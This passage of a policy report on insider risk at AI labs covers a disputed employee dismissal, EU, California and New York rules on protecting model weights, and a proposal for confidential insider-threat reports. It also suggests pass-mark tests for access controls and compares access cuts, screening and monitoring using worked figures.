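If Wang's account is complete, dismissal was much too severe. She made an honest mistake with little apparent harm, and the lab had failed to remove an old permission after she asked. In that case, the lab should have closed her access, reminded her to be careful and searched for other mailboxes with forgotten permissions. But she is one party to a dispute, and her account can be checked against a few records.

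| What to check | Supports a mistake | Suggests misconduct |
|---|---|---|
| IT requests | She asked for removal before she opened the message | She never asked, or asked only afterwards |
| Mailbox log | One message, opened once | Many messages over several weeks, or searches for particular subjects |
| Message to the executive | Sent within minutes | Sent after someone else had noticed |
| Forwarding and copying | None | She sent the contents to someone else |
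| Earlier cases | No previous warning | A written warning for something similar |

The removal request is useful evidence, but the log matters more. Suppose Wang asked for removal in June and then searched the mailbox for her own name every week until September. She and the IT department would both be at fault. If she never asked for removal but opened only one message and reported it at once, a reminder would be enough.

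OpenAI's statement that all three broke its policies more than once could also change the result. If OpenAI had recorded other serious breaches by Wang before deciding to dismiss her, the mailbox might be a small part of the case, but the company should have told her about the others. Breaches it found only after dismissing her would not explain the decision.

The case is hardest if she opened the message deliberately because she believed it would show that executives were hiding a danger, and then took it to the attorney general. SB 53 could protect the report, but it is much less clear whether it would protect her decision to open the message. The federal anti-hacking law would probably not apply, because the Supreme Court held in *Van Buren v. United States* (2021) that it does not cover people who misuse access they already have. A fair decision-maker would treat the opening and the report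 separately. They could warn an employee for searching a colleague's mailbox, but would have to be careful that the warning was not a disguised punishment for the report.

### Why security teams want secrecy and speed

Security teams have good reasons to act quietly and fast. Ali Alzabarah flew to Saudi Arabia the morning after Twitter confronted him. Linwei Ding downloaded the stolen files to his own computer after an investigator at Google questioned him. An employee who learns exactly how a lab traced a leak can explain it to the next leaker. A public accusation may also be unfair to the employee and could lead to a defamation suit.

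Security teams can also argue that dangerous work depends on trust. In a statement quoted by ABC News, OpenAI said its work is impossible without "a high degree of trust". A manager who no longer trusts a researcher with a weapons finding can hardly be expected to keep sharing new findings with them while a committee deliberates.

Most of these reasons are weak once the lab has copied the evidence and closed the person's access, which can take less than an hour. A suspended employee can't open anything more. They can still repeat what they remember, but so can a dismissed employee, who may be angrier. Ten working days of pay for a researcher on $520,000 a year is about $20,000, which is very little compared with the cost of wrongly dismissing a good one.

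The lab can usually tell an employee what it believes they did without revealing how it found out. Sometimes it can't, for instance if it identified them by giving each reader a slightly different version of a document. An independent decision-maker could then examine the evidence the employee can't see, and the written allegation should say that the lab is withholding some of it.

Privacy is a good reason for OpenAI to tell newspapers little about three former employees, but it does not explain why Korbak received nothing in writing, if his account is correct. Silence inside the company also leaves colleagues to guess which behaviour is dangerous, and their safest choice is to avoid outside evaluators altogether. Wang wrote that former colleagues were hearing "vague rumors" about the three. A lab can tell its staff which rule a dismissed person broke and who made the decision, without releasing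 the evidence. It can also offer to publish an outside reviewer's findings if the employee agrees.

Espionage cases may justify a longer delay. If the FBI asks a lab not to alert an engineer suspected of working for a foreign government, the lab could postpone the written allegation while quietly limiting what the engineer can open. The delay should have the same safeguards as closer monitoring after an outside warning, including independent approval and an end date. A researcher suspected only of talking to a safety organisation should get the allegation in writing at once.

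## Outside requirements and testing the controls

No law sets out in detail how an AI lab must control the staff who read its safety data. The EU, California, New York and the White House have each set rules or obtained promises that touch on insider risk, but these mostly concern the models. A lab could meet nearly all of them and still let hundreds of employees open its red-team transcripts.

### The EU code of practice

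The most detailed measures are in the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, part of a code of practice that the Commission published in July 2025 for companies with the most capable models on the European market. Signing the code is voluntary, and Meta declined. These companies are still bound by the EU law behind the code, the AI Act, so any company that doesn't sign has to show by other means that it protects its models adequately.

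Each signatory lists the attackers its security should stop, and must include insiders. It runs background checks on employees and contractors who have, or might reasonably obtain, "read or write access to unreleased model parameters" (the weights) or to the systems that manage this access. It also trains staff to recognise and report insider threats, and checks at least every six months which people and software may use the weights. A signatory can replace any of these measures with another that achieves the same aim.

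The code's definition of insider threats is broader than these measures. It covers hostile acts by people with access to "sensitive organisational resources", which could include a dangerous-capability finding. But the security commitment concerns the theft, unauthorised use and unauthorised release of models, and the only accident the definition includes is a model leak. The definition doesn't cover a tester who leaves a red-team transcript on a train, and it probably doesn't cover a staff member who snoops on a neighbour's chats.

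Privacy law covers staff who snoop on user conversations. The GDPR requires companies to secure personal data in proportion to the risk. California will require large businesses to have yearly cybersecurity audits, with the first reports due in April 2028. These audits examine, among other things, whether staff can see only the personal information their duties require. User conversations therefore have some legal protection, but red-team outputs and capability findings have almost none because they usually contain no personal data.

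The code also gives examples of a healthy risk culture, such as anonymous surveys in which staff say they are comfortable raising concerns, and no retaliation against people who report serious risks to the authorities. These examples are in tension with the definition of insider threats, which mentions "disgruntled employees", because a researcher who has complained about a danger for months could count as both a disgruntled employee and someone raising a concern.

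### Disclosure laws in California and New York

SB 53, the California law that protects some safety researchers who report dangers, also requires large developers to publish a safety framework. According to the law firm Mayer Brown (2025), the framework must describe how the developer secures "unreleased model weights from unauthorized modification or transfer by internal or external parties". This requirement covers insiders, but only for model weights. Developers must update the framework at least once a year, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *California enacts AI frontier model disclosure law* (2025).

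The law requires a developer to follow the framework it publishes, but leaves most of the framework's content to the developer. The state attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a violation. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues, 2026) points out that the law sets no minimum standard for the framework. A developer that promises quarterly access reviews and skips one has broken the law, but it could largely avoid that risk by promising nothing specific.

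New York's RAISE Act is due to take effect on 1 January 2027. Delaney and colleagues describe its text as "substantially identical" to California's, so it has the same gap. A lab with a framework for California probably needs to change little for New York.

### The White House accord

Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the accord's four layers: controls on what models can do and how they behave, an internal team that checks those controls, an outside auditor, and an independent board committee. As Mascellino describes them, none of the layers covers which employees can read which information.

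In December the companies agreed to "hire an external auditor to monitor model safety by December 31, 2026", according to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, and to have "minimum internal standards for internal controls" by 31 January 2027. President Trump called the agreement morally binding, but the pledges are voluntary. Stan (2026) notes in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

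The accord may still affect insider risk, because the auditors will become insiders. Anyone who checks how a model responds to requests for weapons help will probably see red-team outputs. Each lab should apply the same access expiry dates and reading rules to auditors as to other outside evaluators, especially if several labs hire the same firm. The lab could also ask the auditors to test staff access, which would add little to a contract it has to write anyway.

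| Requirement | What it protects | Does it bind? |
|---|---|---|
| EU code of practice | Mostly weights | Voluntary, but the AI Act behind it binds |
| SB 53 | Weights | Yes, though the lab chooses the standard |
| RAISE Act | Weights | Yes, from January 2027, with the same limit |
| White House accord | The public, from what models do | No |

### The insiders Anthropic leaves out

Anthropic has admitted that its security does not stop every insider. Its February 2026 risk report, which Delaney and colleagues quote, placed "sophisticated insiders" outside the scope of ASL-3, the security standard the company then applied to its strongest models. Anthropic wrote that defending against them "requires security investments beyond what we've currently achieved".

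Anthropic added the exclusion to the standard in May 2025, about a week before announcing that it had put ASL-3 into effect. The exclusion applies to insiders who have, or can request, access to systems that process model weights. Ryan Greenblatt, the safety researcher whose contacts OpenAI later investigated, objected at the time. He argued that outsiders couldn't tell how many employees had this access, and that the change might exclude much of the technical staff even though Anthropic treated it as minor.

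There is a good case for admitting this limit, because a lab that claimed to be safe from an employee working for a foreign intelligence service would probably be wrong, and readers can plan around a limit they know about. OpenAI's framework says that safeguards "need to be robust to" malicious actors inside the company as well as outside it. That aim is sensible, but it doesn't identify which insiders could still defeat the safeguards.

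Greenblatt's objection is also good, because the exclusion depends more on access than on skill. An ordinary engineer with the right login would count as sophisticated. A lab can limit access to weights to a small group, since only software has to read the files. The same exclusion for safety data would leave out everyone whose job is to read the data, and they are the people most able to misuse it. Stating the limit separately for each data store would be clearer. For example, a lab could say that its controls should catch an investigator who snoops alone but might miss one directed by a foreign agency.

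### A proposal for confidential reports

In an April 2026 paper for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a research organisation, Delaney and colleagues proposed that labs regularly give regulators evidence about insider threats. They group the evidence under means, motive and opportunity.

On means, a lab would show how much more harm an insider could do with an unreleased model than with a public one. On motive, it would describe its vetting for high-risk jobs, list security violations whether or not anyone intended harm, and say how many people it had flagged. On opportunity, it would give the approximate number of employees and contractors with each kind of access, explain how it monitors them, and say whether staff have a confidential way to report that someone is targeting them. Labs would report every three months, and also within 14 days of any event that undermined their argument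 that using the model internally was safe.

The proposal covers misuse of models but not other harm by insiders, such as snooping on users. Labs would report how many people can use "helpful-only" models, which lack the usual safety filters. This matters for red-team outputs because anyone with access to such a model can ask it for new weapon instructions. A lab that restricts its transcripts should therefore restrict these models just as tightly.

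Delaney and colleagues want labs to file the insider evidence in a confidential annex, because a malicious employee could use details of vetting, access rules and monitoring to get around them. For the same reason, companies rarely publish the results of penetration tests, in which hired experts try to break in. This reasoning is convincing for alert limits and unfixed weaknesses, but less so for simple counts. Learning that 30 people can open user conversations would tell users a good deal and give a thief almost no help, so labs could publish the counts and file the rest in the annex.

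The proposal also treats a low number of flagged staff as a sign of safety if vetting is thorough and deterrence is strong. But a lab that barely monitors anyone would also flag almost nobody, so the number means little until the lab knows its monitoring works. Delaney and colleagues accept a similar point when they say that access controls and monitoring give the strongest evidence if labs regularly test them by trying to defeat them.

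### Tests with pass marks

A year without incidents is weak evidence that controls work, but tests can show within months whether they do. The EU code names some tests but sets no pass marks, so the marks below are suggestions that a lab should adjust after its first round of testing.

| Test | Suggested pass mark |
|---|---|
| Sampled access review | All 60 sampled permissions serve a current task |
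| Marker records | A reviewer responds within an hour to all 20 test openings |
| Leavers' access | No login works an hour after the person leaves |
| Rejected applicants | Every file is complete, and a second reviewer agrees with at least 9 decisions in 10 |
| Staff survey | At least 70% of everyone asked say they would report a concern |

**Access reviews.** Someone outside the team picks 60 permissions at random and asks each holder's manager which current task requires it. If all 60 pass, the lab can be about 95% confident that fewer than 5% of its permissions are unjustified, by the same rule of three that applies to clean incident records. A lab where only 1% of permissions are unjustified would still fail about 45% of the time, so a single unjustified permission should lead to a second sample, not a reprimand. Managers may defend every permission out of habit, so the tester should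 also check when each holder last used theirs. If a data store has only 30 readers, checking all of them is easier.

**Marker records.** A lab that has planted invented conversations can test whether anyone responds when they are opened. A tester with ordinary access opens or exports one of these markers 20 times over several months, without warning the reviewers. If the reviewers respond every time, the lab can be 95% confident that it would catch at least 86% of similar attempts. Some attempts should be at night or at weekends, and some through an AI assistant, which may open the record under a different account name. A perfect score is little evidence that the lab would catch a spy who opens only records their job requires, since that person would have no reason to open a marker.

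The code's phrase "periodic personnel integrity testing" could also cover tests that tempt real employees. For example, a lab might hire an actor to pose as a recruiter and offer money for test results, then count how many people report the approach. This could be useful if the lab told staff in advance that it runs such tests and did not punish those who stayed silent. An actor should never pose as a regulator or a journalist, because employees would then have to wonder whether the next one was real.

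Every quarter, a tester lists everyone who left, searches the logs for logins after they left, and checks whether any of their accounts or shared links still work. The lab should judge itself by the slowest case, because a median or average can hide a long delay. If it closes 49 people's accounts within ten minutes but leaves one former employee's open for 90 days, the median is at most ten minutes and the average is under two days. For contractors' workers, the hour allowed for removing access should start when they stop work, not when their employer reports it.

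The lab should also measure how soon after an employee resigns it checks what they have copied, with a limit of one working day. By its own account, xAI took two weeks in Xuechen Li's case.

**Rejected applicants.** A lab seldom hears from people it wrongly turned away after a background check. An auditor should review every refusal that followed a background check in the past year, and check that the record belonged to the right person and that the lab sent the notices on time. A second reviewer then decides each case without seeing the applicant's name or photograph. If the two decisions often differ, the outcome probably depends too much on who reads the file.

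The auditor should also compare groups. When nearly everyone succeeds, refusal rates are more informative than success rates, and the "four-fifths rule", a common American benchmark, can mislead. Under the rule, a group's success rate is suspicious if it is below 80% of the highest group's. Suppose a lab makes conditional offers to 100 white and 100 Black candidates, then withdraws 2 of the white candidates' offers and 10 of the Black candidates' after checks. The success rates are 98% and 90%, so the lab easily passes the test. Yet it rejected Black candidates five times as often, and chance alone would produce so large a gap only about 3% of the time.

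An outside firm runs an anonymous survey asking employees whether they would report a colleague who misused data, whether they would report a danger their manager was ignoring, and whether they know how to make a report. The lab should calculate percentages out of everyone surveyed, because frightened employees may not answer. If 300 of 500 employees reply and 90% of those say they would report a concern, the result is 270 of 500, or 54%. The firm should hide results for any team with fewer than ten replies.

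People don't always do what they say they would in a survey, so the lab should also send a few test concerns through its reporting channel and time the responses. Repeating the survey after a disputed dismissal would be especially useful. The three researchers OpenAI dismissed warned that their former colleagues were now afraid to speak, and a survey from before the dismissals would have given the company a way to check this.

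### An illustration with 500 readers

Passing these tests shows that the controls work as designed, but a lab still has to decide which deserve the most money and effort. The following example uses invented figures to show how to compare them. Suppose 500 people can open a store of user conversations, and one person in 1,000 misuses such access each year. The lab can expect an average of one incident every two years. An incident lasts a year on average without monitoring and a month with it.

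| Control | Incidents expected per year | Average length in months | Months of misuse |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.5 | 12 | 6 |
| Cut access to 100 people | 0.1 | 12 | 1.2 |
| Screen out a tenth of would-be misusers | 0.45 | 12 | 5.4 |
| Monitor everyone | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 |
| All three | 0.09 | 1 | 0.09 |

Cutting access prevents the most incidents, while monitoring prevents the most months of misuse. When an employee reads a former partner's messages, the number of incidents matters more, because most of the harm comes from the first reading. How long misuse lasts matters more when someone copies thousands of accounts over half a year, as Ali Alzabarah allegedly did at Twitter. If monitoring took longer than 2.4 months to catch people, cutting access would do better on both measures.

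If the true rate is one in 10,000 rather than the guessed one in 1,000, every figure for incidents and months falls tenfold, so the ranking stays the same. The rate does affect whether any of the controls is worth its cost.

Monitoring may also deter some misusers. If it deterred a fifth of them, roughly in line with the fall in theft at the restaurants that Pierce and colleagues studied, the lab could expect 0.4 incidents, still four times as many as with 100 readers. Even a perfect check at hiring would also leave 0.4 incidents if only 2 in 10 misusers already intend harm when they apply.

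The advantage of cutting access depends on who loses it. The illustration assumes that the 400 people who lose access are as likely to misuse it as the 100 who keep it, but many of the 400 may never have used their access. If nine-tenths of the misuse would come from the 100 who read conversations every day, cutting the list would leave 0.45 incidents, the same as screening. If their share were even higher, screening would do better. Before deciding, the lab can check its logs to see who uses their access, because removing unused permissions reduces risk less than the shorter list suggests.

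Impostors can reverse the ranking. Suppose a foreign group applies only for jobs that involve reading conversations and, without identity checks, gets one false employee into such a job each year. Cutting the list to 100 people would not reduce that number, because the impostor would hold one of the 100 jobs. An identity check that catches nine in ten impostors would reduce the expected number from 1 a year to 0.1.

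Cost can also reverse the comparison between screening and cutting access. A $300 check on each of 500 people costs $150,000. If they stay for four years on average, screening prevents 0.2 incidents over that period, at $750,000 each. Cutting access prevents 0.4 incidents a year. If approvals and waiting cost the lab $100,000 a year, that is $250,000 per incident. Above $300,000 a year, screening is cheaper per incident prevented. A lab with a slow approval system could easily exceed that, so how quickly it answers requests affects the choice of controls as well as the mood of the staff.

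The hardest case is a single determined spy. If the lab cut access from 500 people to 100 at random, the spy would have a one in five chance of keeping it. But a foreign agency would recruit someone whose job needs the data, so the spy would almost certainly be among the 100. Screening at hiring would not help if the agency approached the person afterward.

Monitoring could still limit the loss. Suppose the spy takes one record a week for two years, 104 in all. If monitoring has a 5% chance of catching them each week, the expected loss falls to about 20 records, and with a 1% chance it falls to about 65. That is a large reduction if the records are conversations, but it doesn't help protect a dangerous-capability finding that fits on one page, because the spy can take it in the first week.

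Limiting what each person can read protects better against a spy than shortening the list of readers. Suppose a lab has ten equally dangerous findings and all 100 people can open all of them. One spy could then take all ten, but only one if each person's access were limited to a single finding. A lab that fears spies more than snoopers should therefore divide its findings among small groups before spending more on screening or monitoring, even though doing so harms safety research.
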